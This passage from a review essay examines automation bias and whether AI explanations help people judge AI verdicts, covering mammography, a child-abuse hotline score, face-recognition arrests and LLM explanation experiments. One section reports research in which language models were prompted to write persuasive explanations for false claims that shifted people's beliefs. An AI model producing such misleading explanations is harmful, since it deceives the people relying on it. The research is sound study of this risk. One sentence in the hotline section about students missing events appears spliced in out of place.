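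The last column gives lower bounds on d′. A group's H is its accuracy when the suggestion was right, but its F is uncertain because a radiologist who made a mistake might have chosen a third category that was neither correct nor suggested. If every mistake copied the suggestion, F was 80% for the inexperienced group, and they accepted wrong suggestions as readily as right ones. Any other mistakes would make F lower and d′ higher. For the very experienced group, d′ was at least 0.8, so experience did improve their ability to tell good advice from bad.

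The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, not aided reading with unaided reading, so it does not show how many of the twelve mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly alone. Some of the mistakes would probably have happened anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the experiment's figures cannot be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The rate of wrong suggestions, three in ten, was also set by design. A hospital's AI might be wrong less often, and a radiologist who had used it for months would have had time to learn where it fails.

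In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a newer study, nine readers looked at twenty brain scans, once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, such as a harmless variation in which an artery divides into two channels and rejoins. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false alarm. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 unremarkable ratings to 14, and very experienced readers gave 19 both times.

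The result for the very experienced readers is more encouraging than the mammography figures, but it rests on very few people, since each group contributed only 30 readings. A difference between the tasks could also explain the gap. The aneurysm AI marks a place on the scan, so readers know which vessel to examine, and those who have seen many divided arteries can dismiss the mark quickly. A BI-RADS category applies to the whole mammogram and doesn't show readers where to look. Under Fok and Weld's account, readers should over-rely more on the category because it does less to help them verify the answer, and even a mark without words should give an expert some of the benefit of an explanation.

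No one has shown that the more fluent output of language models makes automation bias worse among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as a plausible concern, but none of the studies it found had tested it directly.

### When true cases are rare

Most of the advice in the mammography experiment was right. In a fraud queue, most of the flags may be wrong because fraud is rare, just as most positive screening mammograms are false alarms because few of the people screened have cancer. Suppose a bank's classifier catches 80 of the 100 frauds among 100,000 payments and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. About 7% of its flags are right, and only about one in 5,000 of the payments it passes is fraudulent.

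A reviewer at this bank could learn to dismiss the classifier's flags, which are usually wrong, and to accept its decisions not to flag, which are almost always right. Someone who released every flagged payment without reading it would be correct 93% of the time, and the reviewer has even less reason to question an unflagged payment. The reviewer would probably then rely too little on flags and make errors of omission elsewhere in the account.

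People who move between ordinary work and a queue selected by a classifier may also carry a threshold for suspicion from one to the other. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that when AI sorts mammograms by risk, a radiologist's list may contain a larger proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does. The radiologist may then change the threshold for calling a scan suspicious without noticing. The change is appropriate if it matches the new proportion of cancers, but harmful if the radiologist keeps it when returning to an unsorted list.

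Von Felten and colleagues studied a related problem, an AI that has learned from data with the wrong proportions of each disease. They asked 46 lay people in the United Kingdom to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Participants had been told that colds were extremely common and that dengue was very rare in Europe. One AI had learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other had learned from data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue, so it diagnosed dengue far too often. Participants saw 60 patients with each AI, and both AIs were right on exactly half of them.

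When participants' first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the balanced AI's answer 55% of the time, but to the unbalanced AI's only 12% of the time. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the balanced AI's answer 42% of the time and to the unbalanced AI's 25%. The two AIs were equally accurate on these patients, so the pattern of their errors must have made participants less willing to follow the unbalanced AI, whether it was right or wrong.

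Von Felten and colleagues think participants noticed the bias and stopped relying on the AI. But participants may simply have believed the instructions, which said that dengue was very rare. That would have given them good reason to reject a string of dengue diagnoses, since they could not have known that the invented patients came from data in which dengue was as common as a cold. A reviewer who knows that fraud is rare might reject correct fraud flags for the same reason.

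Yet the AI influenced participants even while they resisted it. The longer they worked with the unbalanced AI, the more often they diagnosed dengue in their first answer, before seeing any advice. If reviewers respond similarly, those using a classifier that flags too many payments to new payees could gradually come to see new payees as suspicious, even as they complain about its false alarms. A log of how often they override its flags would not show this change. But the experiment changed the AI's training data and kept the mix of patients much the same, so it does not directly show how reviewers behave as true cases become rarer.

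### Hotline staff and miscalculated scores

Records from working systems are weaker evidence of cause than experiments, but they cover decisions in which a mistake can harm someone. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses an unusually informative set of records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county runs a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect, and staff decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 it gave them a tool that turns hundreds of items of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool displays no reasons for the score. If a child's predicted risk of being placed outside the home is high enough, it also labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff then need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

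For some time a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the tool, often zeros for families that did have a history, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. They excluded calls on which staff had no discretion, which left 11,802 from before and after the tool's introduction.

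Staff did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after they started using it, but afterwards the calls they chose matched the risk scores more closely. Among calls whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They did not follow the score blindly either. When the screen displayed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the calls whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. The visits that followed support their judgment, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Staff were also about equally likely to investigate the highest-risk calls whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. The students, by contrast,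 missed 41% of unannounced events.

Staff did less well when the tool overstated the risk. They investigated 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The lower rate for mislabelled calls is an improvement, but it is almost exactly the rate at which staff had investigated the truly highest-risk calls before the tool existed. The label probably still influenced them, and the need for a supervisor's approval would have added to that influence. Some of the mislabelled calls may also have deserved a visit, since most of the miscalculations were small and staff consider more than risk.

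The data can't show whether anyone noticed that a score was wrong. Staff may have formed an opinion from the call itself and given the score limited weight. That would produce much the same pattern, because the fault did not affect the information about true risk in the call. The distinction may matter little to the county, but it matters for the design of a reviewer's screen, because staff would then be protected by having their own evidence rather than by any skill at spotting a bad score.

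De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest it may have helped that staff could hear the caller, could look up the family's correct records, and had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. A new employee who has always had the score might do worse. The type of decision may also matter. Most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, while research on people who ignore algorithms mostly concerns predictions about the future. The hotline's decision is partly a prediction, whereas a fraud reviewer makes a diagnosis. Reviewers working through a queue are also under time pressure, which earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues links to over-reliance.

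The tool never gave reasons, so there is no comparison with a display that did. De-Arteaga and colleagues think reasons could have either helped or hurt. If the screen had listed the inputs behind each score, staff might have noticed that a family with a long history had zeros in every field. Or they might have trusted the list, stopped opening the original records, and missed more of the children whose scores were too low.

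### Arrests after face-recognition matches

In one well-documented failure of police face recognition, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. According to Kashmir Hill's *New York Times* article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his driving-licence photograph. The match came in a document marked as an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. A detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams, and police held him for about 30 hours.

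The line-up was a weak check on the software's match because it also relied on facial resemblance. The software searches a very large set of photographs for the face most like the one in the video. If the thief isn't in the set, the software can still return an innocent person who resembles him, and anyone who compares that person with the video is likely to see the resemblance. A useful check would have drawn on evidence other than Williams's face, such as where he was at the time. The *Washington Post*, in *Arrested by AI* (2025), counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches, and judged that basic police work, such as checking alibis, would probably have cleared most of them before they were arrested.

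These cases show that officers in real investigations sometimes accept a match without checking it, despite a written warning not to, but they don't show how often. A wrongful arrest comes to light because someone fights the charge, while newspapers don't report matches that officers checked and rejected. Without a count of those rejected matches, no one can calculate the rate of over-reliance from these cases or tell whether a list of reasons against the match would have reduced it. Controlled face-matching experiments, including some that delay the computer's advice, are better suited to that question.

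The European Union's AI Act (2024) names automation bias in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output and can disregard or reverse that output. For remote biometric identification, which includes some police face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this for the police where it would be disproportionate. Skitka's experiment with training and partners gives these measures only modest support, though her pairs worked together and the Act requires separate confirmation. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety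 rules (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 14 probably would not cover a bank's fraud queue, because the Act's entry on credit scoring makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

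## Laboratory experiments with reasons for the verdict only

The mammogram readers and the hotline staff saw verdicts without reasons, so their mistakes don't show what difference reasons would have made. To find out, researchers give two groups the same verdicts and show the reasons to only one group. In early experiments of this kind, reasons seemed to help, but the AI was usually far better at the task than the people it was helping.

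### More agreement, but no more accuracy

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that when an AI is much more accurate than people, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even a bad reason. In one earlier experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time when working with the AI, which was still less often than the AI alone (87.0%).

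Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the AI was only about as accurate as the participants. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighting of the words that mattered most in a review or a short written argument for an LSAT question.

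In every group that had the AI's help, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone. But adding explanations to the recommendation and confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. With explanations, people accepted more of both the right verdicts (H) and the wrong ones (F).

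The comparison was demanding, because a low confidence score already warns people to be careful. But *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared predictions with and without explanations and reached much the same conclusion. Predictions tended to help people, and adding reasons gave no particular benefit.

### Neutral and persuasive narratives

Language models can now write a whole argument, which is a fuller kind of reason than highlighted words. Marusich and colleagues tested whether such arguments work any better. They recruited 320 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Half predicted whether secondary-school students would pass a course, and half predicted whether American adults earned more than a certain income. For each case, participants saw a table of facts, such as weekly study time or marital status, and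 a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model was right about roughly two-thirds of the students and three-quarters of the adults.

A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw a narrative explaining it, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant decided 20 cases after six practice cases, and learned after every case whether the decision was correct.

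Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays (F(3,312) = 0.91, p = 0.44, where F is the test statistic, not the acceptance rate for wrong verdicts), although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that it would fall as the narratives became more persuasive. The agreement rate was higher with neutral narratives than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase with mildly persuasive narratives fell just short of significance, and extremely persuasive narratives had even less effect, possibly because their exaggerated and manipulative language put people off.

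Accuracy had not risen, although following a fairly accurate AI more often should raise it a little. To find out why, the researchers ran an unplanned analysis of right and wrong predictions separately. Reliance on wrong predictions had risen as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups more. The true effect on accuracy may not be exactly zero, though. If both kinds of reliance had risen by six points and the AI was right 70% of the time, accuracy would have risen by only 2.4 points, which an experiment with 80 people per display could easily miss.

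The extremely persuasive narratives also slowed people down, but the researchers' measurements leave out part of the time every narrative took. Timing started when the prediction appeared for participants who saw only the prediction, but for the others it started after the whole narrative had appeared, one word at a time. The program waited an average of about a sixteenth of a second per word, so a hundred-word narrative took about six seconds to appear, and any reading participants did in those seconds wasn't counted. The experiment therefore doesn't show that neutral narratives take no extra time, and in a fraud queue that reading time would be part of the reviewer's working day.

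### Reasons for wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured time from the moment the question appeared, so their figures include reading time. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Theta answered half of the questions incorrectly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

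In the table, H, F and the times come from Kim and colleagues. The times are averaged over right and wrong answers. The other two columns are calculated from H and F.

| Display | H | F | d′ | Correct | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 44.5% | 58 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 47.7% | 64 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 52.6% | 79 |
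| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 51.5% | 82 |

Participants who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which is why d′ is negative. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a trial run had answered correctly, so the wrong answer was usually more plausible.

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and were the only addition to do both. People took about 20 seconds longer per question with sources than with the answer alone, while the extra time with explanations was not statistically significant.

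Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in ways that showed the answer was wrong. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with these explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

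In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of wrong labels with and without an explanation. The 589 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's feedback and could then change their rating. Some saw only a label, and others saw a label with an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Wrong labels alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation to the wrong label raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

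Danry and colleagues also found that wrong explanations changed ratings more than accurate ones did, and suggest that false claims may be more novel or more emotional. A simpler possible explanation is that misleading feedback can change ratings further, since someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can go up by only one point but down by three. A rating can also change without changing the decision, since a person who moves from 4.5 to 3.5 may still call the headline true.

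Whether the explanation supported its label made some difference. The researchers called an explanation logically valid if the label had to be right whenever the explanation was true. On false headlines, people believed invalid explanations about 0.35 points less than valid ones, roughly as much as a wrong explanation added to the effect of a bare label. On true headlines that the AI called false, the difference was not significant.

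By this standard, most reasons for flagging a payment are invalid, because they make fraud more likely without proving it. "The payee is eleven minutes old", for example, can be true of an honest payment. A reviewer who always noticed that a reason fell short of proof would be hard to mislead, but would also get little help from the classifier's reasons.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, which used two language models instead of human participants. The models explained a program's forecasts of a household's electricity use, then acted as judges themselves. The method used to write the explanations had earned high marks for writing quality in earlier work, but the explanations did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy on any of five tasks. They made the judges more confident, but explanations of a different week's forecast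 apparently did too.

In one task, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted some of the data to make the forecasts unreliable. The language models acting as judges accepted 70% of these forecasts without an explanation and 85% with one. They also accepted more of the sound forecasts, 95.0% without an explanation and 98.3% with one. This gives a d′ of about 1.1 with or without explanations, as the persuasion account predicts. But the result is weak evidence about human reviewers, because the judges were responding to text that they or a similar model wrote.

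### Two results in favour of explanations

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success for explanations. The researchers gave 80 university students ten difficult LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that the model was right on six and wrong on four, and paid the students for each correct answer.

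Students who saw only the model's answer were right 48.5% of the time, less than the 60% they would have scored by always copying it. When the model also explained its answer, accuracy was 72.5%. Students agreed with 89.2% of the model's right answers, up from 62.5%, and corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, up from 27.5%. A greater readiness to agree can't explain both changes, since it would have led students to correct fewer wrong answers.

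The result is impressive but rests on little data. Each group had 20 students, and the difference in corrected errors comes from only four questions. If one or two of ChatGPT-5's wrong explanations were obviously weak, four other questions could have produced quite different results.

The explanations may also have contained more than reasons for the model's answer, because the researchers' prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on how each of the four options related to the question. Students could use these comments to compare the options, which is closer to Fok and Weld's idea of showing the shortest route to every exit of a maze than to an ordinary supporting explanation. The comments may even have helped students understand the question, since the researchers required sufficient English but did not test it.

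Another group in the same experiment saw explanations written by human experts, taken from Bansal and colleagues' study. Those students were right 55.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for students who saw ChatGPT-5's text. The questions and verdicts were the same, so the benefit depended heavily on the explanation's content.

Cohen and colleagues also ran two experiments with visual puzzles, in which people choose the shape missing from a grid, and explanations did not help in either. In the smaller one, 27 students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, either written or a heat map of the picture. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

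The larger puzzle experiment had 100 students in five groups. Seeing the AI's answer more than doubled accuracy, from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5% depending on the display, but no display was significantly better than the answer alone. Students who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any display, although the differences between displays fell just short of statistical significance.

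The other favourable result concerns content moderation. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) gave crowdworkers explanations of the prejudice implied in a post. On toxic posts that are hard to recognise, explanations by experts improved performance by 7.2% and explanations by a machine by 2.4%. This task is the closest of these to a reviewer's work. However, a BiasX explanation interprets the post itself and might help someone who had seen no verdict, so the gains are not necessarily gains over a classifier's verdict alone.

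Machine-written explanations did much worse than expert ones in Zhang and colleagues' experiment but clearly better in Cohen and colleagues'. Language models improved a great deal between the two studies, which may partly explain the difference. But the experts' LSAT explanations were also short, at most two sentences for a correct answer, and the tasks were very different.

### Does verifiability explain the difference?

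Fok and Weld argue that an explanation should help only when it lets people check the answer with less effort than working it out themselves. Most of the results fit this account. The sources that Kim and colleagues provided let people look up the fact in question, and fewer of them accepted wrong answers. A moderator can check a statement of what a post implies against the post itself, and a student can check comments on four options against a short passage.

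The explanations that failed were harder to use in this way. No narrative can establish whether a particular student passed a course, because students with the same study time and family background get different results. Highlighting words in a beer review saves little effort when the review is short. People have to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes, which may be as hard as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues give a similar reason for their mixed results, but note that the AI model and the quality of its explanations also differed between the puzzles and the LSAT questions.

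This classification was made after the results were known, as Fok and Weld's was, so it is easy to make it fit. For example, someone asked in advance whether a written argument lets a reader verify an LSAT answer would probably have said the same thing about both LSAT studies, yet Bansal and colleagues found no significant gain and Cohen and colleagues found a large one. We can explain both results by verifiability only if we distinguish an argument for one option from comments on all four. That distinction is reasonable, but nobody has tested it separately.

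People often don't check an answer even when they can. Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Answers were more accurate when participants opened a source (60.1% compared with 49.2%) and took about twice as long (2.11 minutes compared with 1.08). Participants chose whether to open one, so some of that difference may reflect who they were or which questions they found suspicious. When Theta was wrong, participants who had opened a source gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time.

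Neither verifiability nor the cost-and-benefit account explains why explanations sometimes do harm. When given explanations, participants accepted more wrong predictions in Marusich and colleagues' experiment and more wrong answers in Kim and colleagues'. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, wrong explanations moved beliefs further than wrong labels did. Persuasion accounts for these results better, but it can't account for Cohen and colleagues' LSAT result, where students who saw explanations corrected more errors. Persuasion and verifiability seem to describe different effects of the same text. A fluent reason makes people more willing to agree, but it may also help them catch a mistake if they can check it.

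Reviewers can easily confirm the reasons for flagging the £1,840 payment, but those reasons don't establish whether it is fraudulent, just as a student's study time doesn't establish whether the student passed. This makes the supporting explanation more like Marusich and colleagues' narratives than Kim and colleagues' sources. If reviewers respond as Marusich and colleagues' participants did, they will accept more correct flags and more incorrect ones, without getting better at telling them apart.

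### How the design of an experiment shapes its result

Researchers often make the AI wrong much more often than a good AI would be, because they need enough errors to study. Theta was wrong half the time, and Cohen and colleagues' AI was wrong 40% of the time. As in the thousand-payment example, the AI's accuracy can determine which display leads to more right answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people gave the right answer more often with sources alone (52.6%) than with explanations alone (47.7%). If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would have done better with explanations (72.1%) than with sources (69.2%). Explanations would lead to more right answers than sources once Theta was right more than about 75% of the time.

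The LSAT result is less sensitive to this choice, because students with explanations did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. But at the rates Cohen and colleagues measured, these students would have lost their advantage over the AI if it had been right more than about 81% of the time.

The share of wrong verdicts that reviewers accept matters more in a fraud queue where most flags are wrong than it did in any of these experiments. But reviewers who expect false alarms will probably be more suspicious than Theta's users were, so the laboratory acceptance rates may not apply to them.

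Some of the wrong explanations also came from prompting a model to justify a false claim. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why a wrong answer was correct. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 complete a sentence such as "This is true because" for a false headline, then selected explanations that stayed close to the headline and repeated few words. A model that makes a real mistake might give a vaguer or less confident reason, which would be easier to reject. Kim and colleagues say that the explanations they requested resembled those ChatGPT gave when simply asked the question, which is some reassurance, although their participants could not ask Theta anything further.

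Most participants were lay people or students with nothing at stake beyond a small payment. A fraud reviewer who has seen thousands of new payees knows that a new payee is weak evidence of fraud, and may judge a reason faster and better than a crowdworker would. Experience helped the mammogram readers resist wrong suggestions, though it didn't protect them completely. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who called themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were, if anything, more easily misled by wrong explanations of false headlines, but their self-ratings measure only how much they think they know. Only experiments with working reviewers can show whether professional knowledge makes supporting reasons safer.

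Judging many similar cases in a row may also affect how people use explanations. In a preliminary study, Bansal and colleagues asked each person to judge 50 beer reviews. By the fortieth, a participant has probably stopped reading the explanations closely and settled on a general policy, such as trusting the AI unless it is plainly wrong. Kim and colleagues' participants had only eight questions and less time to get bored. The longer experiment is more like a reviewer's shift, even if its length makes explanations less likely to help. Marusich and colleagues' participants learned after every decision whether they were right, so they could adjust to the AI's mistakes more readily than a reviewer who hears about a fraud weeks later.

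Several of these experiments also used language models that are now old. Marusich and colleagues generated new explanations with more recent models and compared the texts. They do not expect that repeating the experiment would change the results much, but this is a prediction about people based on an analysis of text. Cohen and colleagues' LSAT result gives some reason to doubt the prediction, because their explanations came from a newer model than GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that the newer model caused the different result.

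### The pooled evidence

A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, the review closest to the question here, compared AI help with and without explanations. According to Marusich and colleagues' summary of it, explanations that list the AI's rules or most influential features often do not improve decisions more than the prediction alone does. The meta-analysis predates current language models, so it does not cover their written arguments.

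Larger reviews have examined whether people and AI do better together than apart, which is a separate question from whether giving reasons helps. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference in average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, was −0.23 (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did outperform the better of the two when that was the person, but not when it was the AI.

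The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents search for new papers, extract the results and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers about generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. The combination again did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that comparison.

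AutoAnalysis also found that the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Explanations may account for the difference, but the finding does not come from comparing them with bare verdicts. Experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in their tasks, participants or AI models, which is why Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

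The gain could also come just from people agreeing with the AI more often. People gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were. In those experiments, an explanation that made people follow the AI more often would raise their accuracy even if it didn't help them spot its errors. The early experiments that Bansal and colleagues criticised had the same weakness. Consistent with this, Vaccaro and colleagues report the association between explanations and gains when they compare people using AI with people working alone, but not when they compare them with whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

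The review also found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001), so experiments that rely on them may understate how much AI, with or without reasons, would help professionals. The agents' work needs more checking. The researchers inspected 30 papers at each stage themselves and used an AI agent from a different model family to check more. They warn that different models may make the same mistakes.

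## Laboratory experiments with reasons for and against the verdict

Supporting reasons often made people accept more verdicts, whether right or wrong. Adding an opposing argument might help people distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones (a higher d′), or it might only make them doubt every verdict. Telling these effects apart requires separate results for right and wrong verdicts, which not every experiment provides.

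### Fact-checking and fake hotel reviews

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) studied 80 crowdworkers who checked factual claims with help from a search engine, a language model or both. People who read the model's explanations were about as accurate as people who used the search engine, and significantly more efficient. But they relied too much on explanations that were wrong.

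The researchers then had the model explain both why each claim might be true and why it might be false. Seeing both explanations reduced over-reliance, but people still did not do significantly better than with the search engine.

The search engine is a demanding comparison because it gives people sources to check, and sources also helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment. A fraud reviewer's equivalent of the search results is the customer's account history, so a two-sided explanation may be no better than reading the history. It could still be quicker, but Si and colleagues report an efficiency gain for one-sided explanations, and two arguments take longer to read than one.

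Reingold and colleagues tested their dissenting explanations on 178 online participants, who judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine. A classifier was right about 12 of the reviews and wrong about 8. The researchers divided participants into four groups of about 45:

- One group saw only the classifier's verdict.
- A supporting group also saw highlighting on the words that favoured the verdict.
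- A dissent group saw the same highlighting, followed by a second classifier's opposite verdict and the words that favoured it.
- A single-classifier group saw the verdict with words for and against it, all chosen by the original classifier.

The dissent group accepted significantly fewer of the eight wrong verdicts than the supporting group (p < 0.001). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. Reingold and colleagues found no increase in accepted wrong verdicts when people saw supporting words rather than only the verdict, although they had also expected one.

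They correctly point out that accuracy would have fallen if the dissent had only made people reject right verdicts, but steady accuracy still implies that people rejected some of them. Rejecting more wrong verdicts adds correct decisions, so the total can stay the same only if people also reject more right ones. For example, accepting the 8 wrong verdicts 15 percentage points less often adds 1.2 correct decisions per person, and accepting the 12 right ones 10 points less often removes 1.2. The true loss may be smaller or larger, because a difference in accuracy that isn't significant need not be zero.

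The single-classifier group's display most resembles the two-sided explanation of the £1,840 payment. That group accepted significantly more wrong verdicts than the dissent group (p = 0.009). Some of the benefit of dissent may therefore come from learning that another classifier disagrees. No group saw the second verdict without its reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the disagreement from the effect of the reasons.

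The researchers also chose only reviews on which the classifiers disagreed. Their main classifier was right about 60% of these, compared with 87% of reviews in general. The study took about 15 minutes on average, but the researchers do not report how long people spent with each display.

### Five displays of an answer to a science problem

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared five displays, including a bare answer, a supporting explanation and a two-sided explanation. They recruited 125 high-school graduates online and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance examination. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Half of the answers were correct. Participants judged whether each answer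 was correct and earned 25 cents for each right judgment.

The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve, but easy enough for them to follow an explanation. Twenty-five people saw only the answer, 25 saw a supporting explanation that a second model wrote afterwards, and 25 saw a two-sided explanation from that model. Of the last two groups, one saw DeepSeek R1's full reasoning and the other saw a summary of it.

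H, F and the share of correct judgments in the table come from Palod and colleagues. d′ and the threshold c follow from H and F. The threshold is more negative for people who are readier to accept.

| Display | H | F | Correct judgments | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
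| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the two-sided explanation was the only display that "genuinely improves users' ability to distinguish correct from incorrect AI outputs". They say it was the only display with which people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. But in their own figures, people who saw the summary also did both. All four explanations have a higher d′ than the answer alone, and the full reasoning, not the two-sided explanation, has the highest.

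The differences are also small for an experiment of this size. With 25 people judging four wrong answers each, there were only 100 judgments per display. People accepted about 7 percentage points fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone. The standard error of that difference is also about 7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of 21 points to an increase of about 6. The reduction of 11 points relative to supporting explanations is also within sampling error, as is the increase in d′ from 0.16 to 0.54, which has a standard error of about 0.25. These calculations treat every judgment as independent, but each person made several, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

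People accepted 66.0% of all answers when they saw a supporting explanation, and 57.3% when they saw either a two-sided explanation or only the answer. This difference falls just short of statistical significance. It is what we would expect if a fluent argument makes people readier to accept an answer and a fluent counter-argument cancels the effect. The results also suggest that the opposing case did not leave people more doubtful than they would have been without any explanation.

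The effect may depend on how much people already know. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 61.5% of the AI's answers correctly with two-sided explanations and 80.0% with the answer alone. When they thought they could solve the problem given more time, they judged 64.0% correctly with two-sided explanations and 47.4% with the answer alone. An experienced fraud reviewer in a hurry may be more like the people who needed more time, since the reviewer could often decide the case by reading the whole record. However, the researchers chose participants who were unlikely to know the answers, so the figures for people who knew immediately may rest on few judgments.

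Participants rated the supporting explanation as helpful more often than the two-sided explanation (83.0% versus 72.4% of the time), although they made slightly more correct judgments with the two-sided one. Palod and colleagues expected the study to take about 20 minutes and do not report time per problem.

### Evidence with no verdict

Some designs withhold the verdict and show only the evidence on each side, as Miller proposed. *Beyond Recommender* tested such a design on 140 online participants, who sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. In a trial run, people working alone were about 80% accurate. Some participants worked with an AI that was right about 90% of the items and the rest with one that was right about 65%, and the researchers told them how accurate their AI was. Participants chose a category first, then saw the AI's help and could change their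 choice.

The AI played one of three roles. As a recommender, it named a category and highlighted words for and against it. As an analyzer, it highlighted words for and against every category and marked the two most likely, but recommended neither. As a devil's advocate, it highlighted words against whatever the participant had chosen and marked an alternative, even when its own prediction matched the participant's choice.

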